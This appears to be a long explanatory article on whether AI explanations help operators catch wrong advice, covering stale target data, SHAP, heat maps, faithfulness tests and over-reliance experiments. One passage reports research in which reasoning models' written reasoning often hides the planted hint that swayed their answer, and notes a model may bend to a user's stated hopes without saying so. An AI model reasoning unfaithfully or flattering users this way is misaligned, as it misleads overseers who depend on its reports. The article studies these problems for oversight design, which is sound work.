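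Some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps and having people review the mismatches. This would probably have caught the Minab entry, though it would also produce false alarms. An enemy could label a base as a school, so a mismatch should lead to a review rather than automatically remove the target.

The most useful date to show on the screen would have been the date of the last observation. Kaine (2026), an American senator who wrote to the Defense Secretary about the strike, says the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target after the analyst raised concerns. A screen that showed only the latest validation date would have made an old entry look recent. If commanders did bypass general warnings, even the right date might not have stopped them. A stronger measure would be software that withholds any entry older than a set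 limit until a named person has confirmed it from new images. Commanders in a hurry could still override the hold, but they would have to do so for a particular building.

An audit would have shown how far to trust the list as a whole. Suppose auditors had compared a random 100 of 1,000 targets with recent images. If 10 per cent of the list was out of date, they would almost certainly have found some bad entries, and commanders would have known to expect about 100 in total. But the sample would have had only a one in ten chance of including the school. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in the military's target database system. The system is centred on a 1980s database that still depends heavily on manual input, and The Decoder reports that its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

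## Showing the system's reasons

A model can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate, up-to-date data. Many explanation interfaces therefore show how the model reached its recommendation, in the hope that an operator will notice when the reasoning is bad. This works only if the explanation correctly describes what the model did and the operator can recognise a mistake in the reasoning.

### How the main displays work

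Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model puts the average patient's risk of sepsis at 10 per cent. A high temperature alone would raise it to 20 per cent, and a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, would alone raise it to 30 per cent. Together they would raise it to 60 per cent, which is 50 points above average. The software has to divide those 50 points between the two values, and the split depends on which value it adds first. SHAP, the best-known method, averages the results over all possible orders.

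| Order | Temperature adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 10 points | 40 points |
| Lactate first | 30 points | 20 points |
| Average, as shown on the screen | 20 points | 30 points |

The doctor sees two bars, +20 for temperature and +30 for lactate. The bars show how the model calculated its score, but not what is causing the patient's illness. Their sizes also depend on which patients this one is compared with. On a ward where every patient has a fever, the same temperature would add nothing and the lactate would add 40. The method behind the stars in TREWS, which replaces one value at a time with the average, would give temperature 30 points and lactate 40, a total of 70 instead of 50, because it counts their joint effect twice.

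A heat map does a similar job for images by colouring the parts that most affected the prediction. Some methods find those parts by covering each patch of the image in turn and recording how far the prediction score falls. Others use the network's internal calculations. A warm colour over the left lung suggests that the model's answer depended on that area, but it does not show how the model interpreted it. A model that recognises pneumonia and one that mistakes an old scar for pneumonia could produce the same map.

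A counterfactual is a change to the inputs that would have changed the recommendation. Suppose the sepsis alert appears at a risk of 40 per cent. A normal lactate would have put this patient's risk at 20 per cent, and a normal temperature would have put it at 30, so either would have prevented the alert. Both counterfactuals are correct, and a screen that shows only one may give the doctor an incomplete picture. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, built a counterfactual display for software that detects attacks on drone networks. Their search considers only values that occur in real data, and they present the results as evidence about the alert, not as advice on what to change. The distinction matters because a drug that brought down the sepsis patient's fever would switch off the alert and leave the infection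 untreated.

Language models can put reasons into sentences in two ways. In the drone study, the language model took the user's question, ran the attribution or counterfactual software, and wrote up the result. More commonly, the model that gives the answer also writes the reasons, either before or after the answer. This text may not match the computation behind the answer. The model has learned to write plausible explanations, and it can write one for a wrong answer too.

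### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

One test of feature attribution is to remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. In the sepsis example, replacing the lactate value with the average lowers the predicted risk by 40 points and replacing the temperature lowers it by 30, which is consistent with the ranking on the screen. In their version of this test, Nguyen and colleagues replace between one and five of the top-ranked inputs with values drawn from the training data, and average the fall in the model's probability. The test can mislead if the replacements create a combination of values that never occurs in patients, because the model's output for that combination means little.

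In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps by replacing a trained network's learned weights with random numbers. If a map reflects what the network learned, this should change it greatly. Some methods did produce very different maps, but others, such as guided backpropagation, produced almost the same map because they mostly traced the edges of objects. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) ran this and other checks on eight kinds of heat map for medical images in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, and every kind failed at least one. A hospital buying a system with heat maps can ask the supplier to run the same tests on it.

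Researchers test written reasoning by planting a cause for the model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. In the rest, the reasoning gave other grounds for the hinted answer. Newer models have replaced both, and their rates may be quite different. The test also covers only the causes that researchers plant.

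In office work, a user's stated preference can act like a planted hint. Suppose a manager asks a language model whether a supplier's bid meets the requirements and mentions that she hopes it does. If her remark changes the answer, the model may still list only reasons drawn from the bid. The list would not reveal her influence, but she could detect it by asking again without the remark.

An explanation can help an operator even if it isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. If a written reason cites a contract clause, for example, a clerk can still look up the clause. And even a faithful explanation can be useless to someone who doesn't know what good reasoning about the case would look like. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations help them catch errors.

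### What people do when the advice is wrong

Early experiments often found that people made better decisions when the AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone would have done even better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51 per cent alone and 75 per cent with explained advice, while the AI alone scored 87 per cent. When an AI is so much more accurate than people, they can raise their scores simply by accepting more of its advice.

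Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others saw those plus an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most. No software at the time could produce good explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the AI's answers. Participants learned after every item whether they had been right, and could earn a bonus, but not just by copying the AI.

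On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI's own score. Highlighting the words behind the answer made no significant difference (88 per cent). Overall scores also barely changed on the other two tasks. But on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because it made them more likely to accept the answer, as panel A did for the fictional doctor.

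Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily judge these reviews for themselves, so they noticed when the AI made obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. If so, people's own ability to do the task protected them from persuasive explanations.

The researchers also tried to make the explanations less one-sided by highlighting the best evidence for the opposite answer too when the AI was less confident than usual. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person can see that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. The explanations also had little to add, because the confidence figure already showed people which answers were more likely to be wrong. In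 each set of 50 reviews, the 25 with the lower confidence contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes.

Participants nevertheless liked some of the explanations. Among those judging beer reviews, 70 per cent of people shown passages that a person had highlighted called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of people shown only the AI's confidence. The first group's decisions were not significantly better. If a hospital asks its doctors whether an explanation panel is helpful, they could therefore say yes even if it doesn't help them detect errors.

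In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness among medical professionals. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it included a heat map.

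The researchers also prepared deliberately biased models, including one that gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Advice from the biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. The clinicians had only a brief introduction to the system, so people who use such maps every day might learn to read them better.

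### Two experiments from 2026

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied how people think about an AI system to find out why an explanation might make them accept wrong advice. They had 200 people judge whether 12 used cars were each worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's answer. About half also saw a SHAP display of the features behind that answer. The researchers manipulated the data so that the AI was wrong half the time, and participants never learned whether they had been right.

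After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the result. Those who found it more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible, and people who held either of these two attitudes more strongly were more likely to abandon right answers for the AI's wrong ones. When the analysis controlled for both attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people scrutinise advice but also encourage them to hand over the decision.

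The evidence for this account is limited. The experiment randomly assigned who saw the SHAP display, but not people's levels of trust or responsibility, and someone who had just followed the AI might have rated it highly for that reason. The display's correlation with wrong switches was only 0.105, or about 0.3 more wrong switches per person over the 12 cars, a difference that chance could produce in a group of this size. The experiment gives a plausible reason why explanations might cause over-reliance, but it does not show that this display caused it.

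The drone study by Nguyen and colleagues found larger differences. They had 57 people with some experience of AI check 20 alerts, of which the detection software got 14 right and six wrong. Participants gave a verdict before and after using their assigned interface. One group had no explanations, another had a dashboard with attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs, and the third could ask a chatbot about the same material. The researchers included both high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence right answers, so that participants could not simply rely on the software's confidence.

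| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Gave up a wrong first verdict when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first verdict when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final verdict correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both explanation groups were more accurate than the group without explanations, but most of the improvement could have come from agreeing with the system more often, since accepting every alert unread would have given 70 per cent accuracy. When people had the right answer and then received wrong advice, those with the dashboard kept their answer about half as often as those without explanations, and those with the chatbot hardly ever did. Nguyen and colleagues think the chatbot's fluent summaries may have made people less inclined to look at the underlying data.

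The other figures allow a rough estimate of the error detection rate. If participants simply accepted or rejected each alert, those without explanations and those with the dashboard both rejected about 1.8 of the six wrong alerts, or 30 per cent, and those with the chatbot rejected 1.2, or 20 per cent. On this estimate, the dashboard helped people accept right alerts without making them miss more errors. It looks worse in the table because the third row counts only cases where people started with the right verdict. With 19 people in each group, the difference between dashboard and chatbot is weak evidence at best. It is still a reason for caution about putting a chatbot in front of an existing explanation tool, since the chatbot users rated their explanations as slightly more useful but had no better results.

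### What the averages show

Single experiments differ in task, display and participants, so several teams have combined them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. The researchers suggested that the field focus less on explanations and more on how to divide tasks between people and AI.

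*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), a newer analysis by the same team, seems to point the other way. The team used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found that people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where it explained itself. The researchers call this finding exploratory. Experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, such as the task or the quality of the AI, and the team tested many such factors without correcting for their number. A larger gain over working alone also doesn't show that people caught more errors.

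A more direct test compares explained advice with the same kind of advice unexplained. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, did this with data from 7,706 people choosing between fixed answers. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. In the beer task of Bansal and colleagues, where scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, that would be a gain of about half a percentage point. In the studies with the soundest methods, the effect was only 0.05 and could have been zero, while those with the most serious weaknesses reported 0.28.

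Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature attribution had an average effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences were not significant. A buyer therefore has no good reason to prefer one type in general. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so even a clear improvement would not have shown whether explanations helped people reject bad advice.

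The experiments may have given people too little chance to learn how to use explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether people's answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. People given explanations but no feedback did clearly worse with the AI than the better of the two would have done alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. People given both tended to do better, by 0.30, but that estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

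This makes sense, because a person can learn that a certain kind of reason tends to go with wrong answers only by finding out which answers were wrong. But none of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so the difference could have other causes. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Many operators work without such feedback. A doctor who gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and sees the patient recover may never learn whether the patient had sepsis.

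### When the explanation itself is wrong

In most of these experiments the explanation at least supported the recommendation beside it, but software can also produce explanations that do not. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, asked 136 people to identify birds in photographs. Of these, 83 did well enough on a test to count as experts. After giving a first answer, participants saw the AI's answer with either a written description or three photographs, without species names, that the AI treated as most similar. In some cases all three photographs showed the species the AI had named, and in others at least two did not.

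When experts had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29 per cent of the time if they did. The mismatch helped experts notice that something was wrong, while three matching photographs of the wrong species often led them to abandon the right answer. Non-experts resisted wrong advice about equally often whether or not the photographs matched. Mismatched written descriptions did not help experts in the same way. A false detail in a sentence, such as a grey head on a bird that has none, seems to have been easier to overlook than a photograph of a different bird.

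The clue could also mislead people when the AI named the right bird but showed photographs of other birds. Non-experts who had started with a wrong answer were then 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's correct answer than when the photographs matched. Experts also followed correct advice less often. People can easily treat a bad explanation as proof that the answer is wrong, when it is only a reason to doubt it.

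In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people in four groups of 40 classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The advice they received was always right, and only the reasons varied. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write right reasons for one group and wrong ones for another. The wrong reasons described features that were visible in the picture but belonged to a different style.

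| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, without support | Change from first test to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Advice with right reasons | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Advice with wrong reasons | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

People shown wrong reasons for the advice did significantly worse than people shown right ones, but not significantly worse than people shown none. Most people shown wrong reasons still accepted the advice, which was sensible because the advice in this study was always right. But the wrong reasons did little to deter them, and wrong reasons for wrong answers would also do little to deter people using a system that sometimes errs.

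The group given wrong reasons did not have significantly lower final scores than any other group, so the scores do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that wrong reasons damaged people's ability to do the task alone afterwards. There was some evidence that wrong reasons harmed understanding. Participants who had read them scored 54.6 per cent when describing the three styles in their own words, compared with 62.4 per cent for those who had seen only the advice. A trainee who learns from an AI system's explanations may therefore pick up the right answers along with some false ideas about why they are right.

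### What explanations are good for

Developers have a better chance than operators of using explanations to find faults. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a program to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 students who had taken courses in machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the program and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing which parts of the images had influenced the predictions, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

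The students were judging the program as a whole, which is a developer's job. A developer can look at hundreds of explanations, notice that snow keeps turning up, remove it from the pictures to confirm the suspicion, and retrain the model. An operator usually sees one explanation at a time and has to decide about one case. In a single picture of a wolf in a snowy forest, a highlighted patch of snow may not seem strange. Operators can still help find such problems if they have a quick way to report odd explanations to someone who collects them, because 50 reports may reveal a pattern that no single operator could see.

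Explanations may also help people learn how a system behaves, as Berger and colleagues hope. The architecture experiment gives reason to doubt that they help much without further support. People who saw right reasons improved by 13.7 points between the first test and the last, and people who saw only the answers improved by 13.8. Those who saw right reasons had a higher final score because they started with a higher one. However, the participants were learning about buildings, not about the AI's weaknesses, and they had no weaknesses to discover because its advice was never wrong.

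The most practical use of a faithful attribution is to show an operator how much her own knowledge bears on a particular recommendation. For example, a doctor may know that her patient has just climbed the stairs. His exertion matters a great deal if the sepsis alert is based mainly on his pulse, and much less if it is based on lactate. The attribution shows her which measurement the alert relies on.

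### When an operator can act on an odd reason

Sometimes an explanation shows that the system's reason is plainly bad. If a heat map for pneumonia highlights the letter that a radiographer placed in the corner of the X-ray, any doctor can see that the model did not base its answer on the lungs. It is less obvious what the doctor should conclude, because the patient may still have pneumonia.

Suppose a system is right in 90 per cent of cases, and gives an absurd reason for 5 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, it would give absurd reasons for 45 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so a recommendation with an absurd reason would still be right 60 per cent of the time. Rejecting it would be a mistake more often than not, but it needs checking, and the doctor should do that by reading the X-ray as if she had no advice.

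A sensible reason is much less informative. The other 925 cases would include 855 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so a recommendation with a sensible reason would be right about 92 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 90 per cent she could have assumed without reading it. If she feels much more confident because the explanation makes sense, she is making the same mistake as the people in the experiments who accepted well-explained wrong advice. With the earlier threshold of a 2.5 per cent chance of error, she should check these cases too.

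The calculation depends on absurd explanations being more common when the system is wrong. If a system gives them equally often whether it is right or wrong, as one using a poor heat-map method might, an absurd explanation does not help the operator judge the recommendation. She cannot tell from the screen which kind of system she has. Someone has to collect explanations for several hundred cases with known outcomes and compare how often absurd ones accompany right and wrong answers.

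Operators need to know the subject to interpret even a dependable clue. Mismatched photographs helped the bird experts keep their right answers when the AI was wrong, but did not help the non-experts do so. A junior doctor may see nothing odd in a heat map that a radiologist would dismiss, and a clerk reading a machine-written summary of tax law may not know which of its reasons a tax lawyer would reject. These people need the most help, and an explanation that merely sounds reasonable gives them a poor basis for accepting a recommendation. When they cannot judge the reasons themselves, they need either evidence they can look up or a colleague who knows the subject.

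## Showing evidence the operator can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a single decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They also argue that it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful.

### Easier to check than to find

In their main example, an AI system reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the screen also shows the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path may mean exploring every dead end, but checking one only requires tracing it. She can accept the valid paths and solve only the mazes where the system failed. She and the system can therefore do better together than either would alone, even if the system is often wrong.

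Operators cannot confirm a forecast from the evidence on the screen. Suppose software predicts that a defendant will commit another crime if released, and highlights his age and criminal record. The judge can confirm that both are correct, and may find it reasonable that the software uses them. But they do not show what he will do, which depends partly on events that have not happened yet. She has nothing to compare the prediction with until after she has made her decision.

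The same type of display can let an operator verify one answer but not another. A highlighted sentence from a trustworthy source can confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but one that praises a film's special effects cannot confirm that the review is favourable, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

Even in the maze, a path can't verify every answer. A valid path proves that there is a way through, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. To check which of three exits is nearest, a person needs the shortest path to each. Similarly, a clerk can confirm that a contract contains a penalty by reading one clause, but has to read the whole contract to be sure that it contains none.

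Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of the tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but five successes are not many, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known.

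### Lowering the cost of a check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and accept advice unchecked when the check isn't worth it. They therefore doubt that over-reliance is simply a weakness of the human mind. Under the checking rule, over-reliance should fall if an explanation lowers C, the effort of a check, or if L, the loss from a mistake, rises.

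Participants saw mazes with four possible exits, along with the exit chosen by an AI system that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the system's path drawn on the maze. When the system was wrong, the path went through a wall. The path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), but reduced it on large ones (50 by 50). This fits the theory, because a person can solve a small maze almost as quickly as she can follow a line through it.

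The researchers then gave other participants the same path as a list of words ("left, left, up, right"). These participants accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the path drawn, and about as many as those who saw no path. The words contained the same evidence, but participants had to trace the maze one step at a time to use it.

In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Designers will rarely be able to copy this display, since a program that can detect that its path crosses a wall could look for another path. But software can sometimes make a mistake visible without having the right answer. For example, it can compare each quotation in a draft with the document the draft cites and mark those that do not match.

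Pay also affected how many wrong answers people accepted. Among 114 people paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, those paid 50 cents accepted fewer. If one answer in five is wrong, a perfect check is worth 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. In ordinary work, though, the person who spends time on a check is often not the one harmed by a mistake. Looking up a clause takes time from a clerk with a quota of replies, but the customer bears the loss if the reply is wrong.

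Mazes require no expertise, and the participants had practised with feedback, so they had seen the system make mistakes. The experiments show that making checks easier can reduce over-reliance, but most evidence that professionals use is harder to read than a line drawn on a maze.

### Documents, passages and a language model's explanation

In offices, the evidence is usually text. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of presenting it. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. The system had filled in five fields for each article, such as the study's location and main finding, and participants marked each of the 15 answers correct or incorrect.

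All the system's original answers were right. To create errors, the researchers asked the same language model for plausible wrong answers and edited them to look no different from the right ones. On average, 30 per cent of the answers participants saw were wrong.

Participants were in three groups of 54. The first group could open and search the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most wording with the answer. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer, but not the article.

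| | Full document | Retrieved passages | Language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how confident they felt, and the explanation nearly halved the time taken. But people with the explanation accepted 86.5 per cent of the answers when only 70 per cent were right, which is a reason to doubt that a manager should choose it on time and accuracy alone.

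These averages are enough to work out the error detection rate. Take 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. Let x be the number of right answers that people accept and y the number of wrong answers that they reject. Then

correct judgements = x + y

answers accepted = x + (30 − y)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes x and leaves 2y − 30, so

y = (correct judgements − answers accepted + 30) ÷ 2

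For the full document, y is (85.7 − 71.5 + 30) ÷ 2, or 22.1, so people with the document rejected about 74 per cent of the 30 wrong answers. The same calculation gives 24.2 (81 per cent) for the passages and 12.2 (roughly 40 per cent) for the explanation.

| Per 100 answers | Full document | Retrieved passages | Language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 30 | 22 | 24 | 12 |
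| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 70 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Error detection rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |

This difference did not show in overall accuracy because most answers were right and the explanation group accepted almost all of those. Irons and colleagues' own comparison of the groups on the wrong answers supports the calculation. The explanation group did significantly worse than the document group, by 1.18 standard deviations, and the passage group, by 1.78.

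The same figures give a d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, of about 2.0 for the document, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanation. A d′ calculated from group averages is rough, but it suggests that the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers and had little effect on their ability to judge them. If all answers took as long as the correctly judged ones, 100 answers would take 55 minutes with passages and 42 with explanations. With explanations, people would save 13 minutes but miss 12 more errors, which may be acceptable for a holiday reading list but not for a table of drug doses.

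The researchers probably made the explanations look more reliable than they were by telling participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, they instructed the language model to justify the answer. For some wrong answers the model produced objections anyway, and the researchers left those in. Participants who believed they were reading an independent check had some reason to accept it. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have helped them more.

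The experiment also left out articles for which participants had hardly opened the supporting information. The detection rates therefore describe people who looked at that information, and hurried staff might do worse. But professionals who know the subject and care about the result might do better than members of the public.

### Links that few people open

Many AI products put the evidence behind a link. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those 13 people ended up with that wrong answer. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant thought the answer was correct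 and noticed the mistake only after checking the sources.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations.

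Yet participants in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) opened a link only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit came from the names of respectable websites, and that merely seeing sources may have made people think harder. If so, part of the benefit would disappear in products that attach respectable links to claims the linked pages do not support. In an earlier experiment with health questions, also cited by Warren and colleagues, people opened links only about 7 per cent of the time.

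Kim and colleagues found another useful clue in the explanations. Some contradicted themselves, as ChatGPT had when it told one participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that both had hosted them twice. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it had none, or when there was no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have contributed. Contradictions are easy to check for because the operator needs only the text in front of her. Finding none is little evidence that the answer is right, since a wrong answer can also be consistent.

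Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as a claim about the energy that windmills produce. Participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw no real explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

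This time, all but three of the 208 participants opened some evidence, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. They may have looked more often than people in Kim and colleagues' experiment because the evidence was easier to reach, but fact-checking may also have seemed more serious than answering quiz questions. Explanations made people less likely to open everything. Without one, 83 per cent did so, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations.

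Participants used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, with no significant differences between the groups. If choosing more research counts as rejection, they caught about 64 per cent of the errors. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence on the screen can stop explanations from causing over-reliance. Their explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, which gave people something to compare. But every participant had access to the evidence, so we cannot tell how people would have done without it.

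People who open a document may still misjudge it. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its style. One treated numbers as a sign of a respectable source. People who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less, so those who most need to check it may be the least inclined to do so.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to assistants that a company, hospital or public body offers in its own name. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which experiments often run together, and between trying to check an answer and succeeding. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking. Few of the experiments used a real organisation's assistant, so the review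 cannot establish how people treat advice that carries an employer's or a hospital's name.

Designers need to distinguish these failures because each needs a different remedy. A clerk who never doubts a reply has no reason to open its source. One who doubts it but faces a 60-page contract may give up, and another may read the right clause but misunderstand it. Blanchard and colleagues found that sources and visible contradictions had more reliable effects than general warnings that the system can make mistakes. In one experiment with medical students, such a warning did not change how often they followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. A warning that applies to every answer does not help an operator choose which one to check.

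### Arguing both sides

The explanations in the CSIRO experiment mostly supported an answer that somebody else had already chosen. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what you should do and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision software to work like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

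His example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. It shows the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses without recommending one. The doctor selects one, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The screen then lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). She can do the same for the other diagnoses before she decides.

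Miller's main argument is that experts already quickly think of a likely answer and then look for evidence that would support or refute it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on a first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it. An ordinary explanation does little to help experts find such evidence, because it supports the system's answer.

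Related experiments give the proposal some support, but not much. Irons and colleagues cite work in which arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance without eliminating it. When Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for the opposite answer, people agreed with uncertain advice less often but were not significantly more accurate. Miller also reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk he gave preferred Bluster, but people have liked explanations that did not help them.

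The idea is harder to apply to the sepsis alert, which is useful because it interrupts a doctor who may not be thinking about sepsis. If the system waited for her to suggest a diagnosis, it would miss the patients for whom she most needs it. It could still alert her to a change in the patient and then show evidence for and against sepsis, but the alert would already favour one answer.

A shortlist can also mislead. If the three likely diagnoses include the right one for 98 per cent of patients, a doctor who considers only those three will miss it in the other 2 per cent. She has over-relied on the shortlist, even though the system made no recommendation. The two columns also don't show how much each item counts. Four points in favour and three against may look almost balanced even when one of them should decide the diagnosis.

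Miller expects the approach to require more mental effort, and admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, when there is time to explore the options. It therefore suits planning an operation better than monitoring a busy radar screen. Even then, the evidence helps most if the doctor can check each item, as she can with the shape of a lesion. A fair test would be to give two groups of doctors the same evidence, give only one group a recommendation as well, and compare their final diagnoses and the time they took.

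### What a selection leaves out

Retrieved passages performed well in the CSIRO experiment, but their usefulness depends on the software choosing the right ones. The program used the answer as its search query and ranked paragraphs by the wording they shared with it. This method is good at finding text that resembles the answer but less good at finding an exception stated in different words.

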